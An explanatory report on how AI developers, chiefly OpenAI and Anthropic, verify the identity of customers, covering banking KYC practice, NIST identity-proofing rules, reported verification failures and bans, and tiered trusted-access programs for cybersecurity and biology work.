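# Identity verification and know-your-customer requirements for frontier AI models

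## What is identity verification for AI models, and why is it used?

Identity verification for AI models means checking that a person or organization asking for access to a model is who they claim to be, usually with a government ID, a selfie or company records. The checks apply mostly to frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and to functions that developers consider sensitive. Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now run such checks on some customers. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for proof of identity before it gives access to certain products, features or models. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may verify users of its model, Claude, when they access certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety or compliance measures.

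Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, judging the risk they pose and monitoring the account afterwards. Identity verification, the part customers notice, is only the first step of KYC.

### Who stands between the developer and the user

Frontier models usually run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. People reach them through a chat application or through a model API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. Each API customer receives a key, a secret string of characters that the software attaches to every request. The provider uses the key to identify which account to bill, but the key does not show who typed the question.

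Often the developer does not deal directly with the person using its model. A software firm may rent a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, build a letter-writing tool on it, and sell the tool to a hospital for its staff to use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it, and notes that these are generally different parties. An intermediary is a cloud platform, routing service or reseller between the developer and the final user. Routing services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many companies' models through one API.

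When people use a model through an intermediary, they may not know who developed it, and the developer may not know who they are. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a model called Ox Alpha that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026, free of charge and without a named vendor. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests, run by unofficial resellers. Seven gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they advertised, and the mismatches clustered among endpoints sold as premium versions of Claude. A developer that verifies its own customers therefore still doesn't know who uses its model through an intermediary, unless the intermediary verifies those users too.

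### Know-your-customer as banks practice it

FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, sets out four basic duties for US banks in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. These include identifying each customer and verifying the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who ultimately owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus an individual who controls it. Without this rule, a money launderer could open an account through a company whose papers are in order.

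The bank then has to understand what the account is for and build a risk profile. The Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, suggests basic procedures for someone with a small balance and routine transactions. A customer who plans to hold a large balance and regularly wire money abroad may need enhanced due diligence, which can include approval by senior management. The profile also gives the bank a picture of normal activity to compare later transactions with.

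That comparison is the fourth duty, continuous monitoring, which includes reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. In February 2026 FinCEN dropped the requirement to verify a company's owners again each time it opens a new account, but kept the monitoring requirement. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text of the international standard behind such rules, goes further when a bank suspects money laundering. The bank should then normally identify the customer and the owner, even if an exemption would otherwise apply.

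AI companies have adopted only parts of this. They identify customers, screen some of them for risk, and ask whether a representative may act for a company. They also monitor use. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, according to Ansari. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, in its public instructions, lists a company's owners among the information an applicant must supply. Banks are also legally accountable to a supervisor for their checks, while AI companies have mostly designed their own. Ansari describes what the large API providers do as authenticated account identity and request tracing, "not full regulatory KYC".

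### A remote check, step by step

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the rules that federal agencies follow when they check identities online. AI companies don't have to follow them, but the rules are a good guide to how a check works and how often it may fail. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three parts. Resolution identifies the single person the applicant claims to be, validation checks whether the evidence is genuine, and verification checks whether the evidence belongs to the applicant.

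They also define three identity assurance levels, which are grades of confidence that a claimed identity is real and belongs to the applicant. A check by phone can reach the second level at most, because the third requires an on-site session with a trained agent. OpenAI and Anthropic do not specify a level in their instructions.

A typical check begins with the applicant holding a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card in front of a phone camera. Both companies refuse photocopies, scans and screenshots. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* likewise call for live capture, which gives some assurance that the document is physically present and that nobody has edited the image beforehand.

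Software then checks whether the document is genuine by looking for signs of tampering and comparing the data in the barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text. The NIST rules also require the service to check the applicant's core details against authoritative or credible records and confirm that the person is not listed as dead. NIST allows the document software to accept up to 10% of false documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

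The next step is a liveness check, which tests whether the face before the camera belongs to a live person and not a photo, recording or generated image. Persona (2022), a verification vendor that Anthropic uses, says these checks look for reflexes that are hard to fake, such as blinking and changes in the pupils. NIST requires that fewer than 7 percent of impostor attempts get through. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a generated video directly into the data stream, which NIST calls an injection attack. Services must therefore look for virtual cameras and signs that the video was manipulated. NIST acknowledges that live capture and liveness checks do not stop every injection attack.

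If the face is live, the software measures its features and compares them with the portrait on the ID. The error limits are much tighter for this step. The system may wrongly match two different people in at most one comparison in 10,000 and fail to recognize the right person in at most one in 100.

These tests catch different frauds. A face match stops a thief who uses someone else's genuine passport, but not a forger whose fake passport carries their own photograph, because the face is live and matches the portrait. Only the document tests and the comparison with outside records can catch that forgery, and the document tests are allowed higher error rates.

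Services screen applicants after these checks or alongside them. Persona offers its clients searches of databases and watchlists. A service may also check whether the applicant's phone number recently moved to another device, or whether several people have already enrolled from the same device. Some services compare the new face with all the faces they hold to find people who have already signed up under another name. NIST permits this but requires a person to review any automatic match before the service rejects the applicant, because the match could be a twin or an error.

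The last step is deciding whether to approve the applicant. Persona's clients can let software approve low-risk applicants and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Genuine applicants will sometimes fail. A service that barely met NIST's limits for documents and faces would reject about 11 percent of them on the first attempt, if the two kinds of error are independent. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. OpenAI offers retries or appeals only in some cases and does not manually override results, but applicants who fail keep their existing access.

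### How business verification works

Business verification means checking that an organization legally exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. The NIST guidelines cover only people, so business verification has no equivalent set of error rates.

The applicant supplies the organization's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if asked, a registration or tax number. OpenAI may also ask for official business documents, a description of what the organization does or how it plans to use the models, and evidence that the applicant is authorized to complete the process. Reviewers can check this information against business registers or tax records, examine the documents, and screen the organization for compliance and other risks. OpenAI then approves the submission, declines it, or asks for more information.

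Anthropic also checks the identity of the person applying for an organization, which ties a named person to the company. Applicants must have a physical ID with them and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI does not always require both personal and business verification. For instance, it asks advertisers only for the business check.

A company can pass all of these checks while revealing little to the provider. A firm registered last month to hide a buyer's identity legally exists, and its director may have the authority to act for it. This is why banks look for a company's beneficial owners.

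### Checks that answer other questions

Login security establishes that the person signing in controls the account. In the NIST process, it begins after the identity check, when the service attaches a password, passkey or other authenticator to the verified account. A thief who steals the login also gains the account's verified status. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, customers in OpenAI's program for cybersecurity work have had to log in with a physical security key since September 1, 2026. The key makes the login hard to steal, and customers also need a verified identity.

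A payment check shows that a card works and that someone will pay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts bank cards as proof of identity, but payment data can still give useful clues. For example, Anthropic found accounts in one suspicious network that shared payment methods. Location blocking relies on where a connection appears to come from. It does not establish the user's nationality, and users can bypass it with a relay in another country. An age check establishes only whether a user is old enough, which a service could in principle do without learning the user's name. OpenAI handles age checks separately from identity verification.

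### Why companies check

Companies most often say they verify identity to prevent misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The approach, from Google DeepMind, includes restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users, monitoring, and training the model to refuse. OpenAI cited misuse when it began verifying organizations that use its API in April 2025, blaming "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its rules. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, compared the measure to a lock on the front door and warned of a false sense of security, since criminals can hijack an account after its owner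 has passed the check. Litan wanted companies to monitor behavior as well, which is the part of KYC that follows the identity check.

Identity checks also make it harder for banned customers to return by opening new accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organization, so a banned customer needs another person's face and identity documents, or a way to fake them, to verify again. To enforce a ban, the provider has to recognize a returning customer, which it could in principle do without knowing the person's name.

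Tracing an offender requires a name. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists this as one of OpenAI's likely motives: connecting real identities with harmful prompts that get past a model's safeguards, such as requests for help with terrorism. The name is useful only while a record of the prompt exists. OpenAI keeps these records for 30 days by default, which limits how far back an investigator can go, and it keeps less under arrangements with some customers.

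Identity verification can also deter distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly distill their own models, but providers object when outsiders do it at scale against their terms. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of this in February 2026. Distillation at this scale takes many requests, and spreading them over thousands of accounts makes the activity harder to detect. Requiring a different real person for every account makes such a campaign more expensive. Some companies tie scrutiny directly to volume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of KYC screening for users with "high output needs".

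Finally, companies check identities to obey the law. Sanctions forbid American firms to do business with listed people and organizations, and export rules can limit who may receive a technology. Anthropic mentions its legal obligations in general terms, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* refers to users' eligibility for its services. This purpose requires different evidence from the others, such as proof of nationality, which a passport provides but a driver's license usually does not. For corporate customers, the difficulty is establishing ownership. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but a subsidiary's registered name and address may not show who owns it.

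### 2025 and 2026 in outline

OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations using its API in April 2025, three months after Bloomberg reported that people thought to be linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through that API. NIST issued its revised identity guidelines in July 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic published its findings on distillation and announced stronger verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. In June 2026 a US order made access depend on nationality, and OpenAI's requirement for physical security keys took effect in September.

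## What do AI companies ask customers to prove?

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for much the same evidence, but failing a check can have different consequences. Customers who fail OpenAI's API check don't gain additional access, such as to an advanced model. Anthropic runs some of its checks on accounts it has already flagged, so its customers may be trying to keep an account they already use.

### OpenAI's check on organizations in 2025

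OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization in April 2025 and presented it as a way for API customers to get access to its most advanced models. Business Standard reported that someone acting for the organization needed a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Having a valid ID did not guarantee verification, because OpenAI did not consider every organization eligible. It told ineligible organizations that they could keep using its existing models and check again later.

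*OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, describes the process from the customer's side. The organization first had to add a payment method, even if it had already bought credits. OpenAI then sent the applicant to Persona, which asked for a live photo of the ID rather than an uploaded file.

What an organization gained by verifying depended on its usage tier. OpenAI sorts API customers into five tiers that rise mainly with spending. According to the same thread, unverified organizations in the lowest three tiers could not use o3 or o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released that month. Those in the top two tiers could use both models but could not receive summaries of their reasoning. No unverified organization could stream o3's answers, or receive the text as the model produces it. A week or so later, OpenAI also restricted gpt-image-1, its new image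 model, to verified organizations.

In another forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI staff said an organization could get o3 and o4-mini without verifying if it belonged to a "trust group". These groups typically consisted of organizations in the top two tiers that also met requirements such as a mature account and good billing signals.

Reasoning summaries are useful to anyone who wants to train a rival model, so withholding them from anonymous customers could hinder distillation. The restriction on streaming is harder to explain, because a customer who waits for the complete answer receives the same words. Developers questioned this when GPT-5 came out. One forum thread, listed under *3 posts were split to a new topic*, asked why unverified organizations could use GPT-5 but not stream it. The thread had more than 10,000 views by November 2025.

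OpenAI's support team told a customer in *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org* that some advanced models might later become available without verification.

### OpenAI's current rules

By November 2026 OpenAI had widened its verification scheme. It may now ask customers to verify their business, their identity or both, for products, features and programs as well as models. OpenAI's general instructions do not name any model that requires verification, so customers find out from a prompt or a notice.

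OpenAI has also tightened its limit on reusing an ID. Under the 2025 rule, a person could use an ID to verify one organization every 90 days, so a consultant who managed several companies could verify about four of them a year. Each person can now verify only one account or organization, so the consultant's other clients have to find someone else to take the check. OpenAI may block access for anyone who tries to verify more.

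OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licenses, state and national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards. The document must include a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts mobile driver's licenses or digital identity cards.

Passing verification does not give a customer access to everything. Approval for one product or workspace may not carry over to another, and some products require a separate review or a list of approved users. OpenAI's programs for security and biology work add their own conditions.

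OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users, too, to prove their identity with a copy of a government ID, to make sure they are eligible for its services. It makes no exceptions to this process and does not explain what prompts the request.

Many of the ID prompts in ChatGPT may instead be age checks. In June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live video selfie. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* ("What! ChatGPT now requires face scans and real-name verification too?") treated the screenshot as evidence that identity checks were spreading to the general public. But the article also describes a system that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to estimate users' ages from signals such as account age and hours of activity. Adults whom the system misclassifies as minors can lift the resulting restrictions with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the region.

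OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that the law in some places requires an age check before a user can continue. In Italy, the vendor Persona carries out this check. A user may therefore show the same document to the same vendor whether OpenAI wants to know their name or only their age, and a screenshot of the prompt is not enough to tell which.

### Anthropic's check on users of Claude

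Anthropic published its instructions for identity verification in April 2026, a year after OpenAI began checking organizations. It started with individuals and what it called "a few use cases", which it did not list. By August it had added business verification for organizations.

Anthropic's requirements changed slightly over those months. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the instructions, shows that users could at first take the selfie with a phone or webcam. Anthropic estimated that the process would take under five minutes. The August version mentions only a phone and adds that the ID must not have expired. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses and identity cards from "most countries" but doesn't name the exceptions.

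Persona collects the ID and the selfie and stores them on its own systems. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on this data. In April it named Persona as the only outside company with access, except in response to legal demands, but by August it was referring to "fraud prevention partners", which could include other vendors.

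Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It added a category called "Verification Data" that was not in the January version, according to ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' policies. The category covers the image of the ID and the details printed on it, the user's photo or video, and the result of the check. It also covers facial geometry templates, the measurements that software uses to compare faces, which count as biometric data in some jurisdictions.

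The policy says users may "choose" to verify their identity when asked, but Anthropic's instructions do not explain what happens to the account of a user who declines. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies to the consumer Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Team or Enterprise plans or the developer platform, a narrower reach than some coverage suggested. Organizations can still be asked to verify, but their own agreements with Anthropic govern the data.

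When the press picked up the new policy in June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). The check would let those users appeal when they might otherwise lose their accounts.

An identity check is better than an immediate ban for a user whom Anthropic has wrongly suspected of, for instance, being under 18. But the triggers in Anthropic's instructions are broader and don't depend on a flagged account. Aciman may have been describing how Anthropic was using the checks at the time, while the instructions allow wider use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that access from an unsupported region can also lead to a check, under rules in force since November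 12, 2026.

### The checks compared

| Who is checked | With what | For which access | Who holds the data | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: API organizations, 2025 | Physical ID from a supported country and a selfie | At launch, o3 and o4-mini for lower tiers, gpt-image-1, and some features such as streaming | Persona collected it | Existing access stayed; support offered no general way to retry |
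| OpenAI: organizations and individuals, late 2026 | Company records, physical ID and possibly a selfie, or both kinds of check | Certain products, features, models and programs, not named in the general rules | Not stated in the general rules | Existing access stays; retries or appeals only where the notice offers them; no manual override |
| OpenAI: ordinary users, occasionally | Copy of a government ID | Eligibility to use OpenAI's services | Not stated in the general notice | No exceptions to the process; users can report technical problems |
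| Anthropic: individuals | Physical ID and possibly a live selfie | Certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, appeals by flagged accounts | Persona; Anthropic can view it | Several attempts, then a help form; separate appeal after a ban |
| Anthropic: organizations | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's ID and possibly a selfie | Certain capabilities and compliance checks | Persona holds the applicant's ID and selfie; Anthropic can view them | Several attempts, then a help form; separate appeal after a ban |

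The table does not include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or routing services such as OpenRouter, but their absence is not evidence that they ask for no ID. Analysts who discussed them offer little more information. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists Google and Microsoft among the companies that might now restrict their services further. It also lists OpenAI, which was already checking API organizations, so being listed does not mean that a company had no checks.

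Two forum posts from April 2025 suggest that OpenAI's requirement also affected customers who used its models through intermediaries. One developer complained that all requests sent through OpenRouter also failed. Another asked for help with organization verification for o3 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Neither post establishes whether the intermediary checked IDs itself or whether OpenAI's restriction caused the problem.

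### Failed checks and unexplained refusals

Developers began reporting failures soon after OpenAI launched its check. People rarely post on a support forum when everything works, so these reports show that failures happen but not how often.

Some of the problems were technical. One developer submitted a blurry photo of a driver's license and could not try again, because the link had expired and the button for a new one kept returning the old link. Another asked Persona for help and was sent back to OpenAI, whose support chat had not answered for days. OpenAI staff eventually found that most of the recent cases occurred because either the applicant had already used the same ID for another organization or OpenAI's system had outdated information about an organization that had recently moved up a tier. Staff told those affected to contact support or, if the ID had already been used, to have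 another owner verify.

Customers were angrier when OpenAI refused them even though their ID had passed. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* (2025), a Californian customer who signed as Mike L says that Persona confirmed the verification on August 8, 2025, but OpenAI still denied access to its advanced models. OpenAI gave no reason and no chance to retry. The customer complained that no other major AI provider demanded a government ID, which stopped being true when Anthropic rolled out its own ID requirement.

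OpenAI staff have told other customers that an organization can trip an "integrity flag" and fail verification even when its ID is valid, which may be what happened here. Persona judges whether the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant, and OpenAI separately decides whether to give the organization access. Applicants had little way of knowing about this second decision.

OpenAI still does not give details about individual decisions. There is a reasonable case for keeping some details secret, since a banned customer who knew which signals led to the ban could avoid them next time. But without any details, an honest customer cannot correct a mistake. Customers could judge whether to try again if OpenAI gave even a general reason, such as a billing problem or an ineligible country.

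OpenAI has also become stricter about exceptions. In 2025 its staff said they could make manual exceptions in rare cases. One customer had sent incorporation papers and several IDs, and believed Persona was rejecting the match because of twelve years of normal aging. The customer had also agreed to share data with OpenAI in return for free use of models that turned out to require verification. Staff investigated and reported that OpenAI had approved the organization on August 11.

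Another customer with a similar problem in April 2026 could not get it resolved. According to *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026), the software that reads text from documents failed because of a language mismatch, and the verification locked. OpenAI's staff investigated but said the system did not allow another attempt, and suggested that the organization keep using the models it already had. The customer replied that it needed the blocked models. OpenAI's current rules do not allow any manual exceptions.

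Even a good identity check rejects some genuine applicants. A service that only just met the NIST limits would turn away about one in nine on the first attempt. OpenAI's error rate may be higher or lower, but without a second attempt, a bad photo or a misread document can shut a legitimate business out of the newest models indefinitely. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form, which is safer for honest users but also gives forgers more chances.

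The limit of one organization per ID also caused failures. One customer verified a personal account first and then could not verify the business account that needed the newer models. Staff advised using another ID or waiting 90 days. Waiting would not help under the present rule, so anyone with both kinds of account is better off deciding which matters more before verifying either.

Passing verification did not always bring access. In *Organization verified but require a verification*, a developer reports that the settings page listed their organization as verified, but the API rejected its requests for gpt-image-1 as coming from an unverified organization.

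Some developers responded by reducing their dependence on OpenAI. One solo startup founder wrote that the ID requirement and other account problems had pushed them into "risk mgmt mode" and that they would keep alternatives ready despite the cost. Forrester expected some users to respond similarly to Anthropic's checks by moving to vendors that don't ask for ID or running models on their own machines.

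Complaints about Anthropic have mostly concerned bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (October 2026) collected reports from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian documents. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic had charged this user for a subscription two days before the ban. Another user appealed without success and could only export the account's data.

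A user in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic's security team. It said that automated systems had detected many signals of violations and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not name any violation. Anthropic's public explanation of bans had also become less specific by then. In April and June, its instructions listed an unsupported location and use by someone under 18 among the possible reasons for a ban after verification. The August version gives only one example, repeated violations of its policies or terms.

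The timing suggests that the passports may have led to the bans. But if Anthropic was mainly checking accounts it had already flagged, as Aciman said in June, some of these users may have been close to a ban before they uploaded anything. Anthropic had also reportedly been blocking people who used a VPN, which disguises a connection's location, to reach Claude from unsupported countries. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check and kept their accounts, so a fixed rule against passports from unsupported countries would not explain all the reports. Anthropic's published list of supported countries restricted where people could use Claude and did not mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report.

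## How do checks rise with the danger of what a model can do?

The ID checks described so far mostly determine whether someone may use an ordinary model or keep an account. OpenAI and Anthropic require further checks when a customer wants help with work that could also help a criminal, such as writing code to break into a computer. Both companies run trusted access programs, which loosen a model's safeguards for vetted customers doing sensitive but legitimate work.

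These programs assume that a company should demand stronger proof of identity only where a mistake would do more harm. Someone who uses a false name to get help with a spreadsheet harms nobody, but someone who uses one to get help attacking a power grid could harm thousands of people. A single check for both would be too burdensome for the first customer or too weak for the second.

Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will handle dangerous capabilities, contain versions of this idea. Google DeepMind's includes vetted user groups, and another developer's includes KYC screening of high-volume customers. Screening by volume makes sense for catching distillation, but it is poorly suited to catching people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, since they may need only a few good answers.

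### How NIST matches the check to the harm

The 2025 NIST guidelines for federal agencies (SP 800-63-4), by Temoshok and colleagues, grade evidence of identity as fair, strong or superior. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out how much evidence each identity assurance level needs.

At level 1, the applicant presents one piece of evidence, and the service checks their core details against credible records. A face match is optional. The applicant can instead return a code that the service sends to an address connected with the document.

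Level 2 accepts any of three combinations: two strong documents, one strong document and one fair one, or a single superior document whose digital signature the service verifies. A passport with a chip can count as superior only if the service verifies its signature. Otherwise it counts as strong at best, and the applicant needs a second document. In a remote check, the applicant must also show that every document is their own, by a face match or by other means such as a code sent by post.

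Level 3 adds little paperwork. Its on-site session can take place in front of an agent or at a supervised kiosk with the agent on video. The service takes and keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image. An agent in the room has to check the person for putty or glue.

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, level 1 identity checks should stop mass attacks that use invented identities or stolen personal data. Level 2 checks should also stop targeted attacks and basic forgeries, and level 3 is for sophisticated attacks.

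To choose a level, an agency describes its service and divides the users into groups according to what each can do. It then asks what would happen if an impostor got in as a member of each group. NIST gives the example of a website for running a water treatment plant, where technicians control the plant and auditors monitor it. The agency also has to count the harm to people who drink the water but never visit the website.

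The agency rates the possible harm as low, moderate or high. It starts from level 1 if the rating is low and from a stricter level if the rating is higher. Before settling on a level, the agency must also consider the harm the check would do, such as exposing personal data or turning away legitimate users. It may then change the level or substitute another safeguard, as long as it records why. Afterwards, it tracks failures, fraud and complaints and adjusts the check. The agency can skip identity checks if it needs no personal information, or if false details would do no significant harm.

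A passport check can expose an impostor, but it won't catch a customer who gives their real name and means to do harm. Trusted access programs therefore also ask whom the customer works for, what they want to do with the model and how well they protect their accounts.

### Project Glasswing, access by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely, so at first it gave access only to a short list of organizations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) gives about 50 at the launch of the access program, Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The 150 that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications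 companies.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that Glasswing gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got similar models. Choosing participants one by one suits that purpose, since a few companies maintain software that almost everyone uses. But it doesn't scale, and a hospital's security team that Anthropic had not chosen could not use the model, however legitimate its work.

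Anthropic then released the same capabilities as Claude Fable, with blocks on risky work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so vetted customers get looser safeguards, not a more capable model. The difference is small for most purposes. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Customers who don't work on the blocked subjects therefore have little reason to go through identity checks.

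### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Security teams whose work does involve those subjects can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on October 6, 2026. The program previously had one level of access and now has three, all with the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tier determines how far Anthropic loosens the safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
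|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
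| Users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every applicant goes through the identity or business verification described in the previous section and explains their security work. Defense Access requires little else. Red Team applicants must also show that they do offensive testing. A testing firm can do this with one item in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalog of software flaws. An in-house team needs proof of its employer's security program, details of the team, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of the testers' skill.

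Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as a public registry or the body that issued a certificate. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Checking with a third party is more useful against shell companies than checking a director's passport, which doesn't show whether the company has ever tested a network.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Running a power grid or a bank is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most such operators. An earlier October version of Anthropic's instructions said that Glasswing members would move into this top tier without a new approval for current models.

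Organizations must also attest to certain security practices. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login besides the password, and replace API keys at least every seven days so that a stolen key soon stops working. For the two higher tiers, the login must resist phishing, and the organization must control the devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. In Anthropic's developer console, the higher tiers work only with API keys turned off.

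From December 15, 2026, Defense Access users will also need a phishing-resistant login, and their software will no longer be able to rely on long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing those keys with Workload Identity Federation, which lets software obtain short-lived credentials.

Anthropic's instructions do not mention inspections to check whether organizations keep the promises in their attestations. But if an organization using the console exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count toward the limit, and the organization may add only members of the team it named in its application.

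Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. For Mythos models, it is kept for 30 days by default. Organizations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable can continue to use it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. For now, customers on Amazon's Bedrock can join only if they already have an exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

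Approval covers work on an organization's own systems, and a company that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service or product. Its staff may use Claude to test a client's network, for example, if the client receives only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also considers applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because those customers would be using the less restricted model without passing any check. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users have direct access to the model and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert.

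### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its program more widely from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and in April the company added tiers that gave more thoroughly verified users stronger tools. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that they arrived days after OpenAI delayed its model Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

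Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some may get Red as an exception.

OpenAI varies access by model as well as by task. At the end of November 2026, Blue approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the customer had Red approval. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model. They need another approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, and their API requests to it must come from approved network addresses. Anthropic gives its members the same models whatever their tier.

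OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly when deciding whom to approve. It may ask about an organization's security capabilities and planned work. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers must switch on the looser safeguards, and the model still refuses some requests after they do.

The conditions for individuals mostly concern login security. Before starting the identity check, an applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key. The passkey must stay on that key, so one saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. According to OpenAI, existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Members who later turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key on the account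 can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again.

Organizations follow a separate process. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that when the company first announced the account-security requirement planned for June 2026, organizations could instead attest that their staff used a phishing-resistant login.

OpenAI does not allow members to resell this access or build it into products for customers. Companies that serve clients can apply to a partner program. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the program covers security products, managed services and customer engagements.

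### Biology programs work through institutions

The biology programs put more weight on affiliation. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* offers the company's main models to vetted organizations, which must give extra information about themselves and their proposed uses. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for the life sciences, requires separate approval. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements can request access and that US university laboratories have their own plan.

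OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes an older program in which the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but the models still refuse to help with weapons.

*Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a report by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. By November 2026, Anthropic was telling researchers that they could apply.

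Relying on institutions probably has fewer drawbacks in biology than it would in cybersecurity. Much dangerous biological work needs a laboratory, which usually belongs to an institution that can answer questions about safety, whereas one person with a laptop can find a serious software flaw.

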